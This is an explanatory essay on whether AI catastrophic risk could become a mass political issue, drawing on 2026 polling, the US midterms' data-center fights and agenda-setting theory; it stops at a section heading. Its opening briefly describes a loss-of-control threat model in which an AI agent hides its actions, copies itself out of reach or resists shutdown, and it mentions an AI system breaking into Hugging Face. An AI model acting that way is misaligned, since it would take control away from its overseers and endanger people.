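# What Conditions Would Turn AI Catastrophic Risk into a Mass Political Issue

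## What does it mean for a risk to become a mass political issue?

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, the collapse of societies or a permanent loss of human control. One way this could happen is misuse, where a person, group or government uses an AI system to do deliberate harm on a scale they could not have managed without it. The standard examples are a terrorist group that gets expert help from an AI system in making a dangerous virus, and a state or criminal gang that uses one to break into the computers that run power, water and hospitals. In both cases, the system does what its user wants.

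The other way AI could cause a catastrophe is loss of control, where the harm comes from the system's own behavior. Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than programming its behavior line by line, so it can end up with aims they didn't intend. In a chatbot, a wrong aim leads to bad answers, but companies also run AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, write and run software, and use accounts and money. The fear is that a capable enough agent with a wrong aim would hide what it was doing, copy itself out of reach or resist being switched off, and that people would never get control back.

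Whether voters and politicians come to fight over AI catastrophic risk is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Discussing the political question requires defining some terms first.

### Concern, salience, politicization and polarization

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue in surveys. Salience is how highly they rank that issue against all others when they say what matters most or decide how to vote. Researchers do not use "salience" consistently, and Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

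Suppose a polling firm interviews 1,000 adults. It first asks each of them to name the most important problem facing their country, then reads out five problems and asks whether each one worries them.

| Problem | Very or somewhat worried | Named as most important |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 88% | 46% |
| Health care | 79% | 22% |
| Crime | 74% | 17% |
| Unsafe dams | 70% | 1% |
| Schools | 66% | 8% |
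| Something else, or no answer | – | 6% |

Seven hundred people worry about dams, but only ten put them first, because the other 690 worry more about something else. The middle column adds up to 377% because people can have any number of worries, while the right-hand column, which counts only each person's top worry, must add up to 100%. A minister who saw only the worry figures would think the public urgently wanted dam repairs. Polls have shown a similar gap for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that concern about losing control of AI was around 60% in various polls, while AI itself ranked low on people's lists of problems.

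Politicization is the process by which a matter left to experts and officials becomes an object of open political conflict. It starts when someone treats the matter as political, which Wiesner (2025), in *Politicisation and Democracy*, defines as marking an issue as collectively relevant and therefore open to dispute. Wiesner gives the example of Greta Thunberg, who sat down in front of the Swedish parliament on August 20, 2018 with a banner announcing a school strike for the climate. A worldwide protest movement followed, though many similar protests have not led to one, and Wiesner stresses that nobody can predict what such an act will lead to.

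Polarization is the division of opinion on an issue along party lines. It can follow politicization but need not, and it can be stronger among politicians than among voters. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, were openly contested in the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one. Members of Congress were more divided. On the scale used in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for an AI booster, Republican members averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

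### How to measure salience

The usual measure is an open-ended question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s. The polling firm Gallup (2026) still asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question doesn't suggest any answers, so an issue registers only if it is already on people's minds. This is a great strength, but the question also has several faults.

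The best-known one is that the answers mix up two things. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue, meaning the weight a person gives it when judging politicians, from the degree to which it is a problem, meaning the gap between what the person wants and what the person is getting. Write *b* for the weight, *S* for what the person wants and *Q* for the policy or outcome they get. Then, in the simplest version,

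importance as a problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the person names whichever issue has the largest product. The weights across all issues add up to 1. Take someone who gives prices a weight of 0.5 and sees a gap of 6, and gives dams a weight of 0.3 and sees a gap of 8; everything else is going fine. Prices score 3.0 and dams 2.4, so this person says "prices". Now inflation eases and the gap on prices shrinks to 4. Prices drop to 2.0 and the same person says "dams", without having had a single new thought about dams.

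In Gallup's American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people named the economy as the "most important problem" (MIP) more often when economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs more often when dislike of Russia rose. As he put it, "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere for our MIP". Asking about the most important "issue" instead hardly helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the two wordings, found strikingly similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". So if more people name AI next year, they might be more worried about AI, or a war might have ended.

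The words "this country" and "today" in Gallup's question are a fault that matters even more for catastrophic risk. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of those words in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009 they randomly assigned a national panel of 906 American adults to four versions of the question. With Gallup's wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. That rose to 7% when the question was about the world today, and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. When the question was about the most serious problem the world will face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named warming or the environment, more than named any other problem. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% with Gallup's wording to 10% with this last version. A telephone survey that November found similar results, with mentions of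 warming or the environment rising from 2% to 21% between the same two versions.

An AI catastrophe would also be worldwide, lies in the future and might be prevented, so Gallup's wording makes people less likely to name it too. The 1% figure is still informative alongside the 25%, because elections take place in one country on one day. A voter who thinks warming is the gravest danger to the world and unemployment the worst problem at home may well vote on unemployment. A low score on the standard question is therefore weak evidence that people are unconcerned about a risk, but better evidence that the risk will not decide many votes soon.

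Someone then has to sort the answers into categories. One of Gallup's categories, "Advancement of computers/technology", could cover both a typist's fear of losing work and a retired engineer's fear of human extinction.

Many pollsters avoid sorting answers by offering a closed list of issues. This gives tidy numbers, but nobody can choose an issue missing from the list, and some people choose a listed issue they would never have thought of themselves. Asking respondents to rate each issue has the same problem as asking about concern. Political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison point out in an explainer for Good Authority (2024) that a respondent can call every issue very important, although people can only prioritize a handful. They add that some researchers doubt how well any stated importance predicts the vote.

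Exit polls, which interview people who have just voted, often ask how much one named factor mattered, and the answers can differ greatly from how voters rank issues. CBS News reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in the 2026 midterms. Yet in an October NBC News poll, cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Both figures can be right, because a voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Reason, a libertarian magazine friendly to data centers, also argues that voters mainly fear higher electricity prices, which are part of the cost of living, the most common top concern in the NBC poll. A voter angry about a power bill might therefore name the cost of living in one poll and call data centers a major factor in another.

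Other measures track the behavior of people or institutions. Counts of news stories measure the media's agenda, the short list of problems journalists are covering at a given time. They don't show whether readers care, or whether coverage shapes readers' interests or follows them, since editors also look for stories that audiences already want. Search data measure the public's interest more directly. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several famous open letters and summits, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when stories about AI and suicide were all over the press. But searches show curiosity, which can be brief, and people who dread something may avoid looking it up or may use different words for it.

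Counts of legislative hearings measure lawmakers' attention, and a committee chair can hold ten hearings on a subject that no voter has heard of. Hearings also come late. Wiesner warns that research confined to parliaments and the mainstream news tends to miss issues that have not yet reached them, and a count of Swedish hearings would have missed Thunberg's strike on its first day. Protest turnout detects such movements earlier, but it reflects the intensity of participants' feelings, the organizers' skill and the weather. A crowd of 5,000 can gather even when the wider public is bored by the subject or hostile to the marchers.

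None of these measures will do alone. The most persuasive evidence would be several of them moving together for longer than one news cycle.

### The three-part test

A risk is a mass political issue when three conditions all hold: many people consider it a high priority, parties or candidates compete over it, and officials expect ignoring it to hurt them politically.

There is no agreed threshold for how highly the public must rank a problem before it counts as a mass political issue. A problem that stays among the top few for months clearly qualifies, and one that only 1% of people name clearly does not.

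Competition means that candidates take positions on the issue and use them against each other. Data centers met this condition in 2026. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line stances in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Candidates who agree can also compete to be the toughest, which makes the issue's effects harder to see in election results. Reason notes that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, and suggests that opposition had become too common to set anyone apart. That explanation is plausible, but the ads may also simply have been ineffective.

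Officials' expectation of political punishment is the hardest part to observe, though sudden changes of position and hurried votes are clues. Officials can also act on a mistaken expectation. Newsweek counted 13 AI boosters among the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats when it went to press. This is weak evidence that voters punished boosters, because it was a bad night for Republicans generally. The party's members lean towards the industry, so most of those who lost would be likely to lean that way too. A nervous incumbent may still conclude that supporting AI lost them their seats.

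An issue can meet one part of the test and fail another. By the NBC figure, data centers were a subject of political competition but did not rank high. In the first days after an earthquake, a country may think of little else while its parties unite. On gun control in the United States, officials fear a group much smaller than the public. Kustov and Dennison use the term "issue publics" for groups of citizens who care intensely about one topic, vote on it, give money and write letters, and they cite gun control as a measure with majority support that such a group has helped to block. When an issue meets all three parts of the test, the public may often move first. In Europe, according to Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, the salience of issues among the public mainly shapes what parties talk about, and parties have less influence on that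 salience.

### AI in general, and its catastrophic risk

AI can become a political issue without the risk that it kills a great many people becoming one. A resident who opposes a data center in town may accept one two counties away, and a zoning ban does nothing to stop an engineered virus. In Newsweek's ratings, the parties' averages were far apart on data centers but close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. By that measure, an election campaign about electricity bills had not made AI safety a partisan issue.

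A poll, speech or bill counts as evidence about the politics of catastrophic risk if it concerns mass death, societal collapse, loss of control, or the misuse and dangerous AI behavior that could cause them. Polls, speeches and bills about power prices, homework or deepfakes are evidence about the politics of AI in general. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over everyday harms could create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks, but this is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

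Policy can also change with little public attention, which is how governments write most of their rules on aircraft maintenance or bank capital. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Barabas, hold that elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome when the public pays little attention. They expect this to favor the technology industry in the United States because of its lobbying power and the Trump administration's sympathies. That is a reasonable reading of Washington in late 2025, but low public attention does not inherently favor either side. If the few officials and experts who follow a subject are worried and no strong lobby opposes them, they can introduce strict rules without demand from voters. They may find it harder to keep those rules once a well-funded opponent appears, because the public that might have defended them has never heard of them.

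## Is AI catastrophic risk a mass political issue already?

AI catastrophic risk is not yet a mass political issue, even in the United States, where AI became an election subject in 2026. Most Americans were worried about AI that autumn, and a majority saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. But hardly any named AI as the country's most important problem, and candidates' disputes over AI were mostly about data centers. Catastrophic risk therefore clearly fails the salience part of the test. There are a few early signs of competition between candidates and of officials fearing punishment, most of them from September 2026 or later.

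### Concern

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce.

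These answers are weaker evidence of public concern about catastrophe than they seem, because respondents can interpret "human control" differently. Someone who favors it may want people to stay in command of systems that can break into power stations, or may only want a person to read her insurance claim.

A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, conducted between September 24 and 27, found even more agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The second figure is more interesting because the question mentions a drawback, although slower development would affect AI companies before it affected most respondents.

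A Politico poll published on September 16 asked about catastrophe directly, and 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters called it almost certain. Concern may have been unusually high at the time, because the poll came out in the same week as a public argument over whether to slow AI down. The heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face.

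That 17% is hard to take at face value. If about one in six voters were almost certain that AI will kill everyone, many of them would probably call it the country's biggest problem, yet in Gallup's polling that month only 1% of adults named technology of any kind. Some people probably give an exaggerated answer because the question is dramatic. Others may believe what they say but expect extinction to come long after their own deaths, or think that no politician could prevent it. The percentages don't distinguish between these groups, and a campaigner would need to approach each one differently.

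A survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, at the end of September, addressed loss of control more directly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. Some respondents may have first encountered the idea in the survey, so their answers, though sincere, may not be very firm.

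A Reuters/Ipsos poll found in October that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). "Risks" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction.

### Salience

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology in May, June and July 2026, and 1% did in August and September. A single extra respondent could account for this apparent rise, because Gallup interviews only about 1,000 adults each time and rounds the results. The figure was also 1% in April and, according to tables Gallup (2026) released in May, in December 2025.

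By comparison, 30% of respondents in September named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Gallup accepts more than one answer, so people who named prices first could still have mentioned AI. Fears about AI were not showing up in related categories either, as 1% named unemployment or jobs and fewer than 0.5% named energy. Over the same year, the share of respondents naming AI barely changed, even though the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

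Other pollsters got similar results with other methods. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues that included AI, so they didn't have to think of it themselves. Even so, only 1% chose it as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% as the second biggest, while 29% put the cost of living first. In July the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted local congressional candidates to talk about. Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of them gave, and AI was not on the list.

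The Democratic pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd among voters' most important issues in September, about level with crime, according to Hashim and colleagues. The ranking means that few people were choosing a candidate because of AI at the time. But a low rank in one year doesn't tell us much about what an issue can become, since candidates have campaigned on crime for decades and presumably will again.

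The latest figures before the election look higher, mainly because the questions let people count several issues as important. In a second AP-NORC survey, of 1,119 adults between October 8 and 12, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the Iran war. Gallup asked registered voters between October 1 and 19 to rate issues one at a time, and 30% rated data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, as EconoTimes reports. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and Iran as the top issues.

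AI is not as close to passing the first part of the test as the 35% figure suggests. In response to the same question, 85% named the economy, so most respondents were naming several issues, and the 35% includes people for whom AI came fifth or sixth.

### The November midterms

In exit polls, a majority of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which persuaded Reason that this had been a data center election after all.

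A week later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described his own post-election survey at a Newsweek event. AI came last among the things that decided people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

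Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments. Reason, counting the day after the vote, reported two losses. But PBS News points out that most Americans had no such measure on their ballot. The places that voted were presumably ones where somebody was already angry or already wanted to build, so the 40 wins do not show how the rest of the country would have voted.

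These results look contradictory until one sets out what each group of voters had to do.

| Poll or vote | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll, November | Say how much AI data centers affected their vote | Over half said crucial or major |
| AP-NORC, October | Name the most important issues in their vote | 35% included AI |
| Gallup, October | Rate issues one at a time | 30% rated data centers extremely important |
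| NBC News, October | Choose the country's most important issue | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Gallup, September | Name the most important problem unprompted | 1% named technology |
| Cygnal, November | Say what drove their vote | 1% said AI |
| Local measures, November | Vote on a measure affecting data centers | Opponents won 40 of 41 |

A voter can give pollsters different answers about how much data centers matter without changing her mind, because the answer depends on how they ask. A hypothetical nurse in Ohio is angriest about grocery prices, then her health insurance, then the war, but she also dislikes the data center being built behind the school and votes to block it. When an exit pollster asks how much data centers mattered, she truthfully says they were a major factor. When NBC asks her to name a single issue, she says prices. When Gallup asks without mentioning any issues, she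 talks about prices and the government.

The ballot measure differs most from the polls because it removes all competition between issues. To vote on prices, the nurse has to choose a candidate who also has positions on health care, the war and everything else. On a measure about data centers, she votes on that issue alone, so it doesn't matter whether she ranks it second or 22nd. Measures on issues that most people rank low can therefore pass easily in local votes, even if those issues have little effect on who is elected to Congress.

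The questions also cover different subjects. Cygnal's figure was for AI, while the exit poll was about data centers, which some voters may see as buildings that use too much water rather than as part of AI. If both candidates on the nurse's ballot opposed data centers, she could care a great deal about them and still truthfully say something else decided her vote.

This evidence doesn't settle whether data centers helped the Democrats win. A Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Climate Power has an interest in that result, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without basing their vote on it. Reason also notes that campaign operatives from both parties told the New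 York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters. Data centers most likely helped the Democrats a little, mainly by giving them a vivid example for their case about prices and corruption.

### Did supporting AI cost lawmakers their seats?

Because 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters, Newsweek concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. If true, this would give every member of Congress a reason to fear the issue. But Newsweek does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which is needed to support that conclusion.

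If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would contain 12 boosters on average and 13 or more about 40% of the time, so Newsweek's result would be quite ordinary. If only half were boosters, a random group of 15 would contain 13 or more less than once in 200 tries, and the result would be worth explaining.

Even then, AI might not be the explanation, because in a bad year for a party the members who lose are the ones in close districts. Those members might be friendlier to AI than colleagues in safe rural seats for many reasons, such as having more technology employers nearby. A fair test would be whether, among Republicans in equally close districts, AI boosters lost more ground since the last election than skeptics did.

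The Senate figures add little. Newsweek counts two boosters among five defeated Republican senators and calls this 60%, although two out of five is 40%. It also mentions South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline". But those ads presented Graham as more interested in the president's data center than in living expenses, so the result doesn't show whether voters were reacting to data centers, prices or Trump.

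Two governors' races are weak evidence against Newsweek's conclusion. Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser, said at the event Mills describes that Greg Abbott, the Texas Republican, and Josh Shapiro, the Pennsylvania Democrat, had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. That is what one would expect if party mattered much more than a candidate's position on data centers, though two races are too few to prove it.

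### Why people oppose data centers

Americans disliked data centers well before the campaign ads began. In a survey between March 2 and 18, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their local area, including 48% strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants had never gone above 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

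Quinnipiac's September figure, from a slightly different question, was 72%. So opposition seems to have been about as widespread in spring as in autumn. But in between, candidates and journalists began to talk about it, which fits the view that an issue can become politically important without anyone changing their opinion of it.

In an April survey, Gallup asked people for their reasons. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About 22% mentioned the quality of local life, citing problems such as traffic and the loss of land for other uses (Fortune, 2026). A similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Concern about AI itself ranked below all of these.

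Energy bills may have mattered less in spring than Reason supposed in November. Among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much wider for the environment, with opposition at 78% among people who worried about it and 52% among those who didn't. The electricity argument may have persuaded more people over the summer, after months of ads about it. Politicians may also have liked the argument because it fitted a campaign they were already running on prices.

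Here too, few people volunteer AI as a reason for their view, but most agree that it played some part when asked about it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked how far five factors had influenced people's judgment of data centers: quality of life, local economic effects, AI development, environmental effects and local resources. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. But "AI development" is a broad phrase. A supporter might be thinking of the race with China, while an opponent might be thinking of programmers who can't find work.

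Focus groups give a better idea of what worries people about AI. Buchanan heard people describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether the facilities would expand surveillance. Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing", but felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Young union members in Michigan feared training for careers that AI might eliminate. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily connected the mood to an older distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms.

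Some of this fear about AI is a fear of losing control, but in the sense of losing one's place in the economy or one's say over a town. Nobody in these accounts is worried about an engineered virus. Some opponents of data centers could be thinking of human extinction, since Gallup's category for concerns about AI could include them. But that category was small compared with the one for concerns about resources, and it probably consisted largely of more everyday worries. A politician who took the 40 local victories as a mandate to regulate the most dangerous AI systems would be mistaken, because few voters had that in mind.

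Those votes may mean more, because a person who distrusts AI companies for one reason may be easier to persuade of another reason to distrust them. Cygnal's respondents also wanted a crackdown on the companies as well as on their buildings. But a crackdown could mean higher taxes on data centers, which a company can pay while continuing to build the same AI systems.

### Competition and political fear

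The argument about AI catastrophe briefly became political in September 2026. The heads of the major AI companies asked for slower development and federal legislation, and Trump replied that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Some Republicans in tight races took a different position. Senator Susan Collins of Maine spoke of balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". Hashim and colleagues, who report these statements, argue that Trump's position will damage him politically. They also think it is bad policy, which may bias their prediction.

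Rogers's statement comes close to electoral competition over catastrophic risk, because it gave voters a position they could compare with an opponent's. But it was one statement in a campaign about other things, and according to the same article, Democrats continued to prioritize affordability.

Voters who did want to act on the issue had no obvious party to choose. Labow reports that in the September AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The lack of a trusted party could attract an ambitious politician to the issue, but it also helps to explain why AI decided so few votes. Voters can't easily reward or punish a party for its position on AI if both parties seem equally bad.

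Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring and found that only 6% placed AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. By autumn, however, congressional Republicans had put forward the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat.

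A late bill on electricity from a senator in trouble is what one would expect from an official who fears punishment. Members of Congress did not rush in the same way to address engineered viruses or AI systems that resist being switched off, and until they do, there is little reason to think they expect to lose their seats over these risks.

### Other countries

In most of the world, AI competes for public attention with more pressing economic worries. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries about their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy came first among 12 broad categories. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries, and that only Taiwan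 had a significantly higher share naming politics. The interviews predate the events of 2026, so they show a starting point rather than current opinion.

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Greece and Brazil were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Campaigners in South Korea would first have to build the concern that is already common in the other four countries. They would then face the same difficulty as campaigners there, which is getting people to prioritize AI over everyday concerns such as paying rent.

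## Why do some problems suddenly command political attention?

Most problems that worry people never become political priorities. The few that do often rise within months, after years when few people but specialists were interested. Political scientists have tried to explain these sudden rises since the 1950s. Their best-known models cover different parts of the process: who wants more attention for a problem, what sets off a surge, when governments act on it and why it ends.

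### How the losing side widens a conflict

Suppose a factory's smoke is ruining its neighbors' laundry. The factory has lawyers and the neighbors don't, so the factory will probably win as long as the dispute stays between them. The neighbors' best move is to involve outsiders, such as a newspaper, a mayor and eventually a legislature.

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) bases a general account of politics on how people widen or contain conflicts. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes the balance between the sides, whatever he does. Losers therefore have a reason to draw more people into a conflict, while winners have a reason to keep it private. Winners can do so by appealing to free enterprise or local control or, more effectively, by making sure that no public agency has the power to intervene.

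Schattschneider's theory predicts that pressure for attention will come from people who are losing in a small setting and expect to do better in a larger one. They needn't be poor. In one of his examples, interests opposed to public housing pushed for local referendums so that voters would notice the projects.

It is less clear whether widening a conflict helps the weak. Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka note in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* that scholars often assume business loses some of its advantage as more groups join in. But a company that sees a dispute spreading can hire more lobbyists.

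Conflicts also compete with each other. Schattschneider thought that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and that the more intense ones push out the rest, so a campaign's opponents threaten it less than a bigger, unrelated conflict does. Campaigners for dam safety might be about to beat the dam owners, then lose the public's attention to a war. This is plausible but hard to test without a way to measure intensity beforehand. If we call the war more intense only because it won, no outcome could contradict the theory. Schattschneider was candid about this, and called a point of view "not something that can be proved".

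### How an event sets off a surge

A disaster can draw attention within hours to a danger that campaigners have publicized for years without success. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea, defines one as sudden, relatively rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

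The last part of that definition matters because a company or ministry that learns of a failure months before everyone else can fix it, hide it or prepare an explanation. When everyone finds out together, the people who manage the risk lose that advantage, and critics who had been losing get a hearing. But many sudden events have no such effect, as the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out, and those that do work differently at different times and in different areas of policy. The definition alone is therefore not enough to predict which future accidents will matter.

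The number of deaths is also a poor guide. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. It borrows from communications theory the idea that everyone who passes on a signal strengthens some parts of it and weakens others. If a laboratory finds a contaminant in a river, its scientists choose which results to publish, a newspaper chooses which of those to print, and activists, officials and neighbors add their own interpretations. Alarm tends to grow when the information is plentiful, disputed or dramatic, or when its wording has frightening associations.

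The effects can then spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated when Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

Kasperson and colleagues also explain why a small accident can matter more than a large one. An event's "signal value" is what it suggests about the future. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little upheaval, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody is in control and worse will follow. An event can have a high signal value without hurting anyone. If regulators resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that those managing the risk are hiding something. The wider effects of an accident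 often seem to depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether institutions look competent and whether there is someone to blame.

The same process can make people too calm about some risks. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanut butter.

Some experimental evidence supports amplification. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaid and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the message changed in ways that amplified the risk.

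Social amplification can fit almost any outcome, though, since a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Measuring either requires a baseline. Kasperson and colleagues use experts' assessments, yet they also deny that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. They left open whether their ideas would ever predict specific reactions. Kasperson (2012) still called them a "conceptual framework" 24 years later in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*.

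### When attention turns into policy

Public fear alone can't produce a law, and officials under pressure to act may have no proposal ready. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains what else is needed by describing three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people notice conditions and argue about which count as problems. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often for years and sometimes with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood.

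Occasionally the three come together and open a policy window, a short period when major change is possible. Suppose an engineer has spent ten years refining a plan for a national dam inspection service. A dam collapses just after voters elect a president who promised to repair public works. The engineer can now present the plan as the answer to the collapse, and the president has a reason to adopt it. If the dam had collapsed two years earlier, under a president who was cutting public spending, the plan might not have been adopted.

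The engineer is what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur. He defined such people by their willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return" (quoted in Mintrom 2019). But Kingdon did not think they could open policy windows at will. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his comparison of them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", and interprets it to mean that their surroundings matter more than their actions.

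The model predicts that a solution must exist before the problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. If this is right, most laws that follow a disaster should closely resemble proposals already circulating beforehand. A researcher can check this by comparing dates and drafts.

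Other parts of the model are less clear. The streams may not be very separate, because people who publicize a problem often do so to promote a solution they already favor. Windows are also much easier to recognize when they led to a law than when nobody used them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the model as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. That makes it widely applicable, but many studies have borrowed the metaphor without doing much to test it.

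### Why policies stay the same for decades

Most policies hardly change between windows. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute this to policy monopolies, small groups of officials, companies and experts who run a policy with little interference. A monopoly depends on a policy image, the mix of facts and feelings by which people commonly understand the subject. If people think of a subject as technical and a bit dull, outsiders have no reason to get involved.

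However, the public image of an issue can change completely. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) gives the example of nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they considered it dangerous and somehow devious.

When the image of a subject changes, institutions that used to leave it alone take an interest. Baumgartner and Jones call these institutions venues. Critics who have failed with a friendly regulator can try a court, a different committee of Congress or a state government, where different people decide and different arguments count. The local votes on data centers in November 2026 gave opponents such a venue, and they won nearly all of those votes.

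A change of image and a change of venue can reinforce each other. A new committee holds hearings and calls witnesses whom the old one ignored. Their testimony produces bad news, which damages the image further, and more politicians see an opportunity. Before the change, the monopoly could answer each complaint quietly, so disturbances tended to die out. Afterward, each disturbance leads to a larger one. The result is a long period of stability followed by a burst of change, a pattern that Baumgartner and Jones call punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology.

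The model predicts that major policy changes will tend to follow attention from institutions that were not previously involved, but it doesn't predict when. It also isn't always clear whether a subject's image changes because a new committee has taken it up, or the committee takes it up because the image has already changed.

### The evidence from budgets

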